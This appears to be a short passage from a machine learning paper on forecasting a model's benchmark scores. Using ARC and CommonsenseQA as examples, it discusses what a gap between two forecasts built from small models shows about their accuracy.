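The two ARC benchmarks have large gaps between the two forecasts whichever value is right, and a developer could have seen this before training the target model. A large gap means that at least one forecast is likely to be off by several points, though it doesn't show which. A small gap is weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because both depend on the same small models and can be wrong in the same direction. For example, if the gap on CommonsenseQA was 1.1 points, both forecasts were too high, by 3.1 and 4.2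 points.
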